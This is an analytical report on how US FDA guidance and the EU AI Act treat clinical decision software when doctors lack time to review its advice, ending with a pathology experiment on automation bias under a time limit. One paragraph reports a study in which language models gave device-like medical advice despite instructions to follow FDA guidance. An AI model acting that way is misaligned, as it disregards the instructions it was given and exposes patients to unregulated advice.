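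Software isn't exempt just because the decision it supports isn't urgent. The FDA describes a program that ranks depression treatments by their results in clinical studies. Its use isn't time-critical, and the agency expects the doctor to have enough time and training to assess the studies. The program is still a device because it doesn't give the doctor the full study reports or show which studies best match the patient. A similar program for cancer drugs provides both and meets Criterion 4. The FDA looks for explanation and training as well as time, much as the coalition did in 2017.

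The cancer example is also optimistic about how much time the doctor has. Reading three full study reports at twenty minutes each takes an hour, and few appointments last that long. Even if the treatment can wait for days, the doctor may not have an hour set aside for reading.

### The evidence that urgency makes bias worse

The FDA also relies on its claim that "automation bias increases" when a situation requires urgent action. The claim is plausible. A doctor who might find the old note about a torn tendon in ten minutes would probably act on what is already on the screen if they had only thirty seconds.

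The guidance cites one work on automation bias, the engineer M. L. Cummings's six-page conference paper *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004), which deals with aviation and military command. Cummings argues that once people accept a computer's solution as correct, they tend to disregard contradictory information or fail to look for it. She adds that time-critical settings can make this worse, and warns against high levels of automation where conditions change quickly and the decision aid is not perfectly reliable.

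The paper supports the FDA's reasoning, but only by analogy with other fields. It gives no measurements of how much more often doctors follow wrong advice when they have two minutes instead of ten. Air defence and emergency medicine both involve quick decisions on incomplete information, but a doctor can often examine the patient again or start a treatment that she can later stop, while someone who has fired a missile cannot reverse the decision.

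The FDA's sentence about urgent action has no footnote in either the 2022 or the 2026 version. In 2022 the citation followed a sentence in which the agency said users were more likely to accept a single output than a list of options. In 2026 it follows the definition of automation bias.

A doctor under time pressure may instead ignore the software and do what she usually does. In the emergency department studies that Born and colleagues reviewed, doctors often failed to respond to alerts that arrived before they had reached a diagnosis. Researchers have tested the FDA's claim more directly in experiments that limit people's time, first in pathology.

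The exclusion would still hold even if those experiments found no effect, because Criterion 4 requires that the clinician be able to review the basis of the advice. She cannot do that without time, whether she then follows the software or ignores it. The experiments' findings matter more for judging how much harm to expect. If the software is wrong for 10% of patients and hurried doctors always follow it, all of those errors reach patients. If they ignore it, patients are exposed to the doctors' own errors instead, which may be more or less common.

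### How soon is time-critical?

The FDA gives neither a definition nor a cutoff in minutes, so developers have to reason from its examples. In these, a forecast for the next 24 hours is too urgent, and one for 90 days after a transplant is acceptable. A company whose program predicts deterioration over the next week can't tell from these examples whether its program is acceptable.

Checking times vary so much that a fixed limit of, say, fifteen minutes would let through some software that nobody could review in time and exclude some that a doctor could check at a glance. It would make more sense to compare the time a review takes with the time available. For example, software would pass comfortably if nine in ten doctors in a test finished the review within six minutes and the decision could nearly always wait thirty. The FDA already notes that developers may need usability tests to show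 that their software meets Criterion 4, so it could ask for this comparison without a new law.

The time-critical category might also include much of hospital care, where most patients are ill enough for some decisions to matter within hours. One example gives this worry some support. The FDA regulates a program that uses daily readings of heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen to predict which people with heart failure will need hospital care, and calls the decision time-critical. The FDA doesn't state how far ahead the program predicts. If the warning came five days early, a nurse could take a few hours to review it before phoning the patient.

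Other examples point the other way. The FDA's list of exempt functions, all of which must also satisfy Criterion 4, includes standard sets of orders for admission to critical care. It also includes a program that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood tests and suggests several intravenous fluids, a choice that a doctor would normally make the same day. A program that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug that is poisonous at high levels, can be exempt, but one that judges whether the patient already has digoxin poisoning and indicates the antidote is a device. The FDA seems to mean sudden danger rather than everything that happens on a ward, but it would help if the agency stated this explicitly.

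The coalition's petition of February 2023 raised a different problem, that regulation may discourage useful products. Fox, in *CDS Coalition requests FDA rescind final decision support guidance*, summarises its arguments, including the claims that the FDA was dissuading innovators and would be unable to keep up with the work it had taken on. A company might, for example, drop an alarm and leave only a risk score in a corner of the record, hoping that this looks less time-critical. A nurse who never opened that page would miss the warning, and the company's effort to avoid regulation would have caused an omission error.

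Ropes & Gray's *The Biden Administration's Swan Song on Digital Health* (2025) reports that the FDA replied to the petition that innovation is "meaningless" without assurance that products are safe and effective. Classifying software as a device doesn't ban it. According to MedTech Dive, Bayesian Health, which makes sepsis-detection software, was among the companies that found the clarity of the 2022 guidance helpful. But a company that already intends to seek clearance has an interest in seeing its competitors do the same, so its support for the guidance doesn't prove that the regulatory burden is light.

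The coalition also argued that the FDA's own records showed no public health problem. The lack of recorded problems is weak evidence of safety because, as Evans and Ossorio point out, exempt software falls outside the usual system for reporting harm. The coalition's argument that the FDA was intruding on the states' control of medical practice is stronger, since states license doctors and discipline careless ones. But a state medical board can do little about a doctor who did her best with only ninety seconds to decide.

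Hospitals often create and configure alerts themselves. The EHR Association, which represents makers of electronic health records, told the FDA in December 2022 that it was unclear who had to ensure compliance in such cases. A hospital could take a tool that a company designed for weekly clinic reviews and set it to page the doctor on call, which would cut the time to review the same recommendation from days to minutes.

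General-purpose chatbots fit the scheme even less well, because the same program can answer a question about cholesterol and then one about a cardiac arrest. In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) tested two popular language models and found that both readily gave device-like advice in a range of scenarios, despite instructions to comply with the FDA's guidance. Covington notes that the 2026 guidance does not discuss AI directly.

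With such models, extra time may not make review possible. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, an article on generative AI and misdiagnosis, argues that the model's stated reasons are further output rather than a record of how it reached its answer. A doctor with enough time could still compare the advice with guidelines and read the studies it cites. That would check whether the advice is right, which is arguably what matters to the patient, but it would not be a review of the advice's basis in the sense that Congress seems to have meant.

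### Petitions and later changes

On 17 January 2025, almost two years after receiving the coalition's petition, the FDA denied both it and Evans's free-speech petition. In its response to Evans, the FDA disputed that the output of decision support software counts as protected speech, and added that its guidance would be lawful even if it did, according to Ropes & Gray.

Less than a year later, the agency relaxed its position on single recommendations, which it had defended in the denial. For time-critical decisions, it dropped its argument under Criterion 3 but kept the same result. It made these changes without a formal comment period, and the National Law Review's *Stranger Things* suggests that opponents could use that omission against the new policy. Anyone can send comments at any time, but Covington warns that the FDA may not act on them until it next revises the document. In September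 2026 the FDA still listed the January version as final.

The FDA's plans for fiscal 2027 concern software it already regulates. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency's top priorities include final guidance on AI-enabled devices and draft guidance on generative AI. The FDA published the list on 1 October and took feedback until 30 November. The generative AI draft could settle how the agency will treat chatbots that give urgent advice, but Taylor doesn't indicate that it will define "time-critical".

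### What regulation as a device adds

A sepsis alarm that the FDA regulates must meet requirements that an exempt program does not. According to Ropes & Gray, the agency's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that companies applying to sell one describe the data behind the software, keep the test data separate from the training data, and generally test at different clinical sites from those where they developed the product. The FDA also wants results for subgroups of patients, because a program can work well on average but badly for older women, for example.

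This evidence is valuable when a doctor can't check each recommendation, because somebody has examined the software's error rate before she has to trust it. Companies may also plan to monitor performance after release, which could show that an alarm has become less accurate as patients or local diseases changed. Under the draft, this monitoring is an optional way for companies to control risk.

Regulation does not give the doctor more time. The stroke patient's condition worsens just as fast when the FDA has cleared the transfer tool, so the doctor still has only minutes to decide. Clearance may even make the doctor less inclined to check the advice, if she takes it as a guarantee that the advice is right for this patient.

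The FDA could account for the shortage of time in testing. For some devices, its draft emphasizes how well the clinician and the software perform together, rather than how well the software performs alone. The result depends heavily on the test conditions. If a program is wrong for 10% of patients and doctors with ten minutes in a quiet room catch half of the errors, wrong advice still reaches 5% of patients. If doctors on a busy ward have one minute and catch only a tenth of the errors, it reaches 9%. A company that tested only in the quiet room would report little more than half the error rate that patients on the ward would face.

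## The European Union's human oversight duty

In the European Union, most programs that advise doctors on diagnosis or treatment are regulated as devices regardless of how much time the doctor has, whereas in the US a shortage of time can make a program a regulated device. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, also requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as "high-risk".

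### How medical software becomes high-risk

An AI system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out two conditions for the first. The system must be a product, or a safety component of a product, under one of the EU laws listed in the Act, such as the Medical Devices Regulation. That law must also require an outside body to assess the product.

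The second condition usually determines whether medical software is high-risk. EU law sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. From class IIa upwards, the manufacturer generally needs a notified body, which is an independent organisation, to assess the product before sale. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually falls in class IIa or higher. A program that helps an oncologist plan chemotherapy over a week would therefore probably be high-risk, as would one that advises a doctor treating a cardiac arrest.

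The Medical Device Coordination Group, a body of national experts on device law, issued a joint FAQ on the two sets of rules in June 2025. According to OpenRegulatory's summary, *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), most AI devices that need a notified body are high-risk under the AI Act, but that status doesn't change their device class. The class depends mainly on how badly a wrong decision could hurt the patient, much like the IMDRF categories, so it is a poor guide to how long the doctor has to decide.

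The second route is a list of uses in Annex III of the Act. It includes systems that classify emergency calls, systems that dispatch ambulances or set their priority, and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a triage system falls under the device route if it meets that route's conditions, and under Annex III otherwise.

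A tool can be high-risk even when a human makes the final decision. In one of the draft's examples, a program listens to callers waiting in a queue and alerts the call-taker to a life-threatening emergency. The call-taker still decides whom to answer first, but the program is high-risk because it classifies the calls. A program that only transcribes calls and picks out keywords is not high-risk. The draft also exempts a tool that shows a commander where casualties are and how warm their bodies are, because it presents facts without ranking anyone.

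The draft lists software that prioritises emergency department patients "without performing clinical assessment" as an Annex III system. Ranking patients by urgency seems to require some clinical assessment, so most useful triage software will probably fall under the medical device route instead.

### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14 of the Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. The article's fourth paragraph lists five things that overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

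Suppose a program advises doctors on how to manage a patient's blood thinner, but its developer tested it on very few people with mechanical heart valves, who can form dangerous clots without the drug. A doctor may have one minute to decide if the patient is bleeding heavily, one hour if the patient needs urgent surgery, or one week if the operation is planned.

| What the overseer must be able to do | One minute | One hour | One week |
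|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's limits and monitor it | Remember the gap in testing | Look up the gap and phone a blood specialist | Read the test results and ask colleagues about odd advice |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that the advice may sway her | Write down her own plan before she opens the program | Ask a colleague who hasn't seen the advice |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Read one line and a dose | See which of the patient's details produced the advice | Compare the advice with guidelines and the full history |
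| (d) Disregard, override or reverse the output | Give the usual treatment instead | Change the plan before surgery | Change the plan, and change it again if new results arrive |
| (e) Intervene in the system or stop it | Close the program | Switch to the hospital's written protocol | Ask the hospital to suspend the program |

With one minute, the doctor can meet clause (a) only if she learned about the heart valves beforehand. The clause also requires monitoring, which she could not do alone even with a week. If she uses the program twice a month and it is wrong for 10% of patients, she will see two or three errors a year, too few to show whether its performance has changed. Monitoring therefore requires somebody to collect results from many doctors.

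Clause (b) names automation bias, which is unusual for a statute. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) notes that the Act names no other cognitive bias and that the legislative history doesn't explain why it names this one. The paper also argues that the causes of the bias don't match the way the Act divides responsibility between the company that makes the system and the organisation that uses it. For example, a company can design a clearer screen, but it can't stop a hospital from giving one doctor thirty patients.

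The clause requires only awareness of the tendency to rely too much on the program. A doctor who suspects she is doing so, and has forty seconds left, can follow the advice or ignore it. Her suspicion may lead her to reject correct advice instead of following wrong advice, but it doesn't help her judge whether the advice is correct.

Clause (c) refers to the interpretation tools available, which gives the company some choice in what it provides. For a one-minute decision, a short display could serve the doctor better than a full explanation. "Give the antidote; few patients with heart valves in the test data" takes about five seconds to read and includes the most important limit. For the planned operation, the same display would contain too little information.

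The clinician can exercise the power in clause (d) in seconds, particularly if she already has a plan of her own. The clause doesn't require her to justify an override, but she still has to know when to override. Only some outputs are reversible in practice, since she can cancel an order on the screen but can't take back an antidote she has injected.

The stop button in clause (e) adds little to clause (d) when software only advises. It matters more when the software acts by itself. The Act also requires the system to halt "in a safe state". If a nurse switches off a program that ranks all the patients in an emergency department, the department needs another way to rank them within minutes, such as a nurse with a triage scale.

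These clauses require the company to make oversight possible, but they do not oblige the doctor to check every output. A doctor who spends her one minute stopping the bleeding instead of checking the output has not breached Article 14.

### What the Act leaves out about time

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26, which covers hospitals and other users, mentions time to review a recommendation, although the Act sets precise requirements elsewhere. Before anyone acts on a remote biometric identification, such as a face match, two competent people must each verify it, with some exceptions for police and border control. Police who search recordings for a suspect's face generally have at most 48 hours to get authorisation. The EU could similarly have set a minimum review time or required a second check for medical recommendations.

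The Commission's draft on products counts "timing or latency errors" among the ways a system can malfunction. This covers slow software, such as when a warning that should give the doctor ten minutes to check it arrives eight minutes late and leaves her two. The company then has a fault to fix. The software hasn't malfunctioned if the warning arrives on time but the patient's condition leaves her only two minutes.

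Article 14's third paragraph comes closest to a rule about time, requiring oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". For an emergency tool these factors can conflict, because the high risk is a reason for more oversight, perhaps by a second clinician, while the urgency is a reason to avoid anything that delays treatment.

The first paragraph requires effective oversight of every high-risk system, and the third governs only the measures that provide it, so it seems a company can't use the context of an emergency to justify less oversight. A more natural reading is that urgency changes the kind of oversight. The company can rely heavily on the doctor's own check when she has a week, but when she has only a minute, it has to do more before the emergency, and somebody has to look at the results afterwards.

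A program's autonomy matters for a similar reason. One program might suggest an antidote, while another orders it automatically unless the doctor cancels within sixty seconds. The doctor can override either one. But if she is busy with the patient's airway and never looks at the screen, the first program orders nothing, while the second orders the antidote as if she had approved it. On this reading, the second program needs much stronger safeguards, even though the deadline is the same.

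### What hospitals have to do

A hospital that uses a high-risk system is a "deployer", and the European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the duties of deployers. The hospital must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. It must also report serious incidents immediately and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

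"Necessary support" could include time. If a hospital assigns a doctor to oversee a program and then sends her more recommendations than she can review in a shift, it has arguably not supported her. But the article leaves the hospital free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures, and a hospital could claim that this freedom covers staffing.

The instructions for use may matter more than the general wording. If a company writes that a doctor needs ten minutes to review each recommendation, the hospital has to take measures to ensure that she gets ten minutes, or use the program only where she can. If the instructions don't specify a time, an inspector will find it harder to make a case. Companies have a commercial reason to leave the number out, since a buyer would quickly work out the cost in salaries.

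### When the duties begin

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of product law. Medical devices in the second group have the later date. A triage system that is only on the Annex III list has to comply eight months earlier, though it may do much the same job as one of those devices.

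A company that puts a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling new copies without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, a deadline that may cover many public hospitals. But a private clinic could spend years using an unchanged system released in early 2028 without any duty under Article 26.

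The Omnibus did not change Articles 14 or 26. However, where product laws already give equal or better protection, the Commission may limit some provisions of the Act, including Article 14 but not Article 26. It must specify where this applies by 2 August 2027.

A larger change may come from a separate reform of device law. The Omnibus moved machinery to a part of the Act where most high-risk duties don't apply directly. MedTech Europe, an industry group, complains in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that medical devices did not get similar treatment, and wants a single route to compliance through device law. The TÜV association, whose members are paid to test products, warns in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the device reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act. Both groups have an interest in the outcome. The European Parliament plans to vote on the reform in December 2026,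 according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026). If devices were treated like machinery, Articles 14 and 26 would no longer apply to them directly.

Guidance on the oversight duty is less advanced than guidance on classification. The Commission's draft classification guidelines date from 19 May 2026, and it planned to adopt final versions by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. The Act provides for Commission guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, which would be the obvious place to discuss time to reflect. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has written its own guideline on human oversight.

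### Whether anyone can oversee a one-minute decision

Some emergency software arguably can't comply with Article 14, whose first paragraph requires that people be able to oversee a system effectively while it is in use. To do so, someone must be able to notice a wrong recommendation and correct it before it harms the patient, which is impossible if the decision takes one minute and a check takes ten. A stop button doesn't help, because a doctor who can't check the recommendation in time has no reason to press it. On this view, the company cannot lawfully sell the product as high-risk AI, however accurate it is.

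Article 14 sets the aim of preventing "or minimising" risks, and it doesn't require a person to catch each error. It also allows the company that provides the system to build oversight measures into it. "In use" can refer to the years in which a hospital runs the system as well as to the minute in which a doctor reads its advice. People can therefore exercise some oversight by deciding beforehand where the system may be used, and some by studying its results.

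In an invented example, a group of hospitals uses the blood-thinner program for 200 bleeding patients a month, and it gives wrong advice for 10 of them. Six of those errors occur among the 20 patients with mechanical heart valves. If the company makes the program withhold advice for those 20, it is wrong for 4 of the remaining 180. Its error rate falls from 5% to 2.2% without requiring doctors to check anything during an emergency. The 20 excluded patients then depend on their doctors' unaided judgment, so the limit helps them only if the doctors do better than the program, which was wrong for 30% of them.

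Monitoring is slower and mostly protects later patients. If a software update doubled the remaining errors from 4 to 8 a month, a monthly review might notice, but eight patients would already have received wrong advice. The reviewers also couldn't be sure the update was the cause, because a program that averages 4 errors a month will have 8 or more by chance in about one month in twenty. They might want a second month of data before suspending the program.

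The reply fits the text better than the objection does. But other articles of the Act already require companies to manage risks and make their systems accurate, so if testing and exclusions count as human oversight, Article 14 could add nothing to those requirements. Its second paragraph suggests that it should do more, since it emphasizes risks that persist after a company has met them. For a one-minute decision, a sensible minimum would be a doctor who can refuse the advice, and named people with the time to study the results and the authority to suspend the program.

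It is hard to establish whether such an arrangement is "effective". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there is no clear standard for when oversight is effective, or for when overseers recognise automation bias, and that compliance tests will be complex. A company could at least test the part that depends on the doctor by planting errors in simulated cases, giving doctors the time they would have on the ward, and counting how many errors they catch.

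## A pathology experiment with and without a time limit

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that bears on the FDA's claim that urgency makes automation bias worse. It gave 28 pathology experts, who examine tissue for signs of disease, the same kind of advice from an AI model with and without a deadline. The experts relied on the model slightly more under the deadline, but they did not give up correct estimates for wrong ones any more often.

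### Estimating tumour cells in ten seconds

The experts had to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure before they test a tumour's genes, because too many normal cells in a sample can hide a mutation. According to *Estimating Tumor Proportion in Smear Slides for Reliable Molecular Analysis*, an overestimate can lead to a false negative result, and an underestimate can lead to an unnecessary second biopsy.

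Counting every cell takes too long for routine work, so pathologists estimate the percentage of tumour cells by eye, often wrongly. Smits, Kummer and colleagues (2014), in *The estimation of tumor cell percentage for molecular testing by pathologists is not accurate*, compared nine pathologists' estimates with manual counts on 47 lung tumour slides. When a sample had less than 20% tumour cells, the study's minimum for a reliable test, the pathologists still judged it sufficient 38% of the time. Estimating is difficult partly because the percentage refers to the number of cells, not the area they cover. Tumour cells are often larger than the immune cells around them, so they can fill half an image while making up only a third of the count.

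Of the 28 participants, 25 were pathologists, two were in training and one was a staff member without a medical degree. Fifteen had more than 15 years of experience. Each participant estimated the percentage in 20 image patches of breast and bowel cancer, first without the AI and then, two weeks later, with its prediction on the screen. The unaided estimates always came first because an expert who had already seen the AI's predictions could not have given an independent estimate.

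The team took its wrong predictions from a working model instead of inventing them. They trained the model on one collection of breast cancer images and applied it to patches from that collection and two others. It was very accurate on about half of the patches and made substantial errors on the rest. Hospitals can see similar errors when their slides look different from the ones a developer used. Participants saw the prediction alongside an example of each type of cell, and could turn on coloured dots that marked what the model had detected.

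In each round, half of the patches came with a ten-second countdown. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper on the same experiment, explains how the team set this limit. They first calculated that a person needs about seven seconds to think, move the mouse and type a number. Pilot testers found that too short, so the team raised the limit to ten seconds, the fastest tester's average time per patch. After three-quarters of the time had passed, the software blurred the image, but it still accepted late answers.

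### Measuring how far advice moves an expert

Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value. They chose 25% because one common method of reading DNA needs at least that share of tumour cells. In a negative consultation, a person changes a correct judgment to a wrong one after wrong advice. For example, if 18% of the cells in a patch are tumour cells, an expert who estimates 20% on her own is correct. If the AI then predicts 40% and she changes her estimate to 30%, which is above the threshold, the case is a negative consultation. In a positive consultation, correct advice leads a person to correct a mistake. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), the first report on the experiment, had already used negative consultations to measure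 automation bias.

The threshold shows only whether her estimate was above or below 25%, so the team also measured deviation, the distance between an estimate and the true value. In this example, deviation rises from 2 to 12 percentage points.

They measured reliance with the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from her first estimate towards the advice. If *I* is her initial estimate, *A* the advice and *F* her final estimate, the usual formula is (*F* − *I*) ÷ (*A* − *I*). Rosbach and colleagues used a normalised version that always stays between 0 and 1:

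normalised weight = |*F* − *I*| ÷ (|*F* − *A*| + |*F* − *I*|)

The vertical bars mean that only the size of a difference counts. With a first estimate of 20, advice of 40 and a final estimate of 30, the weight is 10 ÷ (10 + 10) = 0.5, so the expert moved halfway to the advice. If she had entered 35, the weight would be 15 ÷ (5 + 15) = 0.75. The two formulas agree whenever the final estimate lies between the first estimate and the advice.

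The two formulas give different results when she moves away from the advice. If she enters 15, the usual formula gives −0.25, but the normalised one gives 5 ÷ (25 + 5) = 0.17, which would mean she relied slightly on the advice. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that the normalised measure doesn't show the direction of a change. They also ran a regression to estimate how much the first estimate and the AI's prediction each contribute to the final answer, and it doesn't have this problem.

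Relying on advice can make an estimate more accurate. If two estimates are independent and equally good, their average is usually closer to the truth than either one, so the best weight to give the advice is 0.5. Most people give it less. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 datasets and found average weights of 0.32 when the adviser seemed poor, 0.37 when participants had no indication of the adviser's quality and 0.48 when the adviser seemed good.

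Very different habits can also produce the same average. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, point out that a person who ignores 70% of recommendations and fully adopts the other 30% has an average weight of 0.3 without ever compromising. In their experiment, 89 people estimated the proportions of two colours on a screen with a machine's help, and simple averaging best described what most participants did. The task resembles estimating tumour cells, but the participants were students and online volunteers.

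In Love and colleagues' experiment, people revised their estimates as soon as they saw the advice. The pathologists, by contrast, gave their two estimates two weeks apart, and the second screen did not show the first estimate. An expert who entered 20 and later 30 may have forgotten her first answer and seen the patch differently, rather than changed her mind.

### What changed under the limit

| Measure | No limit | Ten-second limit |
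|---|---|---|
| Average deviation, alone | 13.55 points | 15.29 points |
| Average deviation, with AI | 11.74 points | 12.23 points |
| Negative consultations | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average deviation in negative consultations | 19.42 points | 27.79 points |
| Normalised weight of advice | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The AI improved accuracy overall (F(1, 108) = 8.32, p < 0.01). It reduced the average deviation by 1.8 points without the time limit and by 3.1 points with it, so it made up for much of the accuracy the experts lost under the limit. But the evidence that the limit made them less accurate is weak. When the experts worked alone, the difference between the two time conditions was significant only in a one-tailed test (p = 0.045), which looks for an effect in one direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.09. The limit had no significant effect when all the estimates were analyzed together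 (p = 0.19).

In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, the experts accepted advice that moved them across the 25% threshold. The advice corrected a mistake in 29 of these and produced one in 38, a net increase of nine errors, even though the estimates became more accurate on average. A laboratory that only needs to know whether a sample has enough tumour cells might gain less from such a model than one would expect from the average deviation.

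The 38 negative consultations are 7% of all 560 aided estimates, a rate within the range found by earlier reviews. The 560 include cases in which the expert was wrong from the start or the AI was right, and a negative consultation was impossible in either case. If a correct expert had received wrong advice 100 times, for example, accepting it 38 times would be a rate of 38%. Casu (2026), in *Five Strategies Against the AI Complacency Trap*, misreads the 7% as 7 out of every 100 cases in which a pathologist had first reached the correct conclusion. Casu, the medical chief of a company that sells pathology software, also quotes a statement that the figure "represents real patients receiving wrong answers", but the experiment used public images and no patient received a result from it.

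Some of the 38 negative consultations would probably have happened without the AI. The task is hard, so an expert assessing a patch with 23% tumour cells might enter 22% the first time and 27% two weeks later. If the AI also predicted more than 25%, this change would count as a negative consultation. A comparison group that repeated the task without the AI would have shown how often experts cross the 25% threshold by themselves, but all 28 participants used the AI in the second round.

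Reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 without the time limit to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant increase (t(27) = 2.55, p = 0.017). In the regression, the coefficient for the AI's prediction also rose, from 0.41 to 0.48, while the coefficient for the expert's first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Under the limit, the AI's prediction therefore counted for almost as much as the expert's own estimate.

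Rosbach and colleagues suggest that hurried experts lean on the AI to save mental effort. Another explanation is that the experts judged their own estimates to be less reliable. For two independent estimates without a systematic error, the best weight for the advice is one's own squared error divided by the sum of both squared errors. If the AI's typical error were 13.55 points, the same as the experts' average without a limit, the best weight would be 0.50. With the limit, the experts' error rose to 15.29, which would raise the best weight to 15.29² ÷ (15.29² + 13.55²) = 0.56. This increase of 0.06 matches the one in the experiment. The AI's error here is an assumption and the close match is partly luck, but an increase of this size could be sensible rather than a sign of bias.

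It could also be partly a product of the measurements. If an expert's hurried first estimate is more erratic, it predicts less well what she would have concluded by herself two weeks later. Its coefficient in the regression would then be lower and the AI's higher, even if she trusted the AI no more than before.

More experienced participants also relied less on the AI. The team sorted participants into four groups by experience, from under five years to over 15, and each step up was associated with a weight about 0.06 lower. That difference was as large as the effect of the time limit, though only two participants were in the least experienced group. Experts who felt more confident working alone also relied on the AI a little less, while those who felt more confident with its help relied on it more. Rosbach and colleagues note that experienced staff who rely less on software may also reject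 advice that would have helped them.

The experts followed the AI's prediction more when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate. The prediction had a coefficient of 0.74 in those cases, compared with 0.30 when it was further away. Good judgment probably explains some of this difference, but the AI also tends to be closer to the truth when the expert's first estimate was unusually poor, and an expert who tried again without help would often improve on such an estimate.

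### How errors can grow without becoming more common

Advice can pull an estimate further from the truth without producing another negative consultation. In the earlier example, the true value was 18%, the expert first entered 20%, and the AI predicted 40%. With a weight of 0.48 she would enter 29.6%, and with a weight of 0.54 she would enter 30.8%. Both answers are above 25% while the true value is below it, so the case counts as one negative consultation with either weight, but the second answer is further from the truth.

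The extra reliance creates a new negative consultation for only a few patches. For example, if she had started at 15% and the AI had predicted 35%, a weight of 0.48 would take her to 24.6%, which is still correct, but a weight of 0.54 would take her to 25.8%, which is wrong.

This explains how the frequency could stay the same, but not why the deviation rose from 19 to 28 points. Across all aided estimates, the average weight rose by only 0.06 under the limit. Even if the AI and the expert had started 100 points apart, an extra 0.06 would move her only 6 points further, less than the actual increase of 8.4. Unless reliance rose more sharply in the negative consultations than it did overall, something else must have contributed. Worse first estimates may have played a part, since an estimate can be on the correct side of 25% and still be far from the true value.

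Chance may also explain part of the difference. Each average is based on 19 cases with widely scattered values (standard deviations of 17 and 21 points). A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from about 4 points smaller under the limit to 21 points larger, and it would probably be wider if it allowed for several cases coming from the same person. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that severity worsens when time is short, but they did not run a significance test on these cases, and 38 cases are too few to support so strong a conclusion.

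The result for frequency is uncertain too. Two rates of 7%, each based on 280 estimates, are compatible with a true difference of about four percentage points in either direction. In a larger group, the time limit could have raised the rate from 7% to 11%, and this experiment might well have missed that increase. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that they had too few cases to detect such an effect.

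### When the AI agrees with a mistake

The AI's prediction can lead an expert to abandon a correct estimate, but it can also reinforce an initial estimate that was wrong. If an expert enters 40% for a patch with 20% tumour cells and the AI predicts 38%, she has little reason to look again. The companion paper calls this false confirmation, a form of confirmation bias, which is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes.

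To measure it, Rosbach and colleagues selected 216 aided estimates that were more than five points off, in which the expert's two estimates and the AI's prediction were all too high or all too low. They then looked at how the prediction's distance from the expert's first estimate related to its distance from her final one. For each additional point in the first distance, the second grew by 0.61 points, so experts ended up closest to the AI when its prediction had been close to their first estimates.

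The team expected a time limit to strengthen this pattern, because hurried people often fall back on what they already believe. Instead, the coefficient fell from 0.65 without the limit to 0.56 with it. The team suggests that under time pressure, experts accept more of the AI's advice whether or not it matches their own judgment, so that automation bias partly replaces confirmation bias.

The reported fall in the coefficient could simply reflect a general increase in reliance on the AI, so it doesn't show that experts became less selective. Suppose an expert always moves 35% of the way towards the AI's prediction, whatever it is. If she starts 10 points away from it, she ends 6.5 points away, and if she starts 20 points away, she ends 13 points away. The coefficient is 0.65, even though she treats all advice alike. If time pressure makes her move 44% of the way instead, the coefficient drops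 to 0.56.

Rosbach and colleagues recognised that a fixed weight could produce the basic pattern, so they ran a second analysis. The AI's prediction had a coefficient of 0.60 when it was within 15 points of an expert's wrong first estimate and erred in the same direction, and 0.43 when it was further away. This suggests that agreement matters, but the 0.60 figure comes from only 78 estimates and has a standard error of 0.17, about as large as the difference between the two coefficients. They did not repeat this analysis separately for hurried and unhurried estimates, which they would need to do to support their claim about time pressure.

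Other doctors have shown less of this tendency. In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022) gave family doctors British-style general practice cases and advice from a real cancer risk calculator. On average, the doctors weighted the advice and their own judgment equally, and the advice did not lose much influence when the two conflicted.

The experts rated their confidence at 3.87 on a scale from 1 to 5 when the AI's estimate was close to their own mistaken one, and at 3.24 when it was not. Whichever explanation is right, a hospital that asks staff to double-check only the recommendations they feel unsure about would miss many errors of this kind.

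### From tissue images to treatment

Estimating tumour cells is not urgent. The genetic test that follows takes far longer than ten seconds, and a pathologist who is unsure can usually come back to the slide later. The experiment therefore tested the effect of hurrying, which a heavy workload can cause, more than the effect of a patient's worsening condition. It is also an imperfect model of workload because, as Rosbach and colleagues note, pathologists normally feel pressure from the number of samples waiting, not from a countdown on each one.

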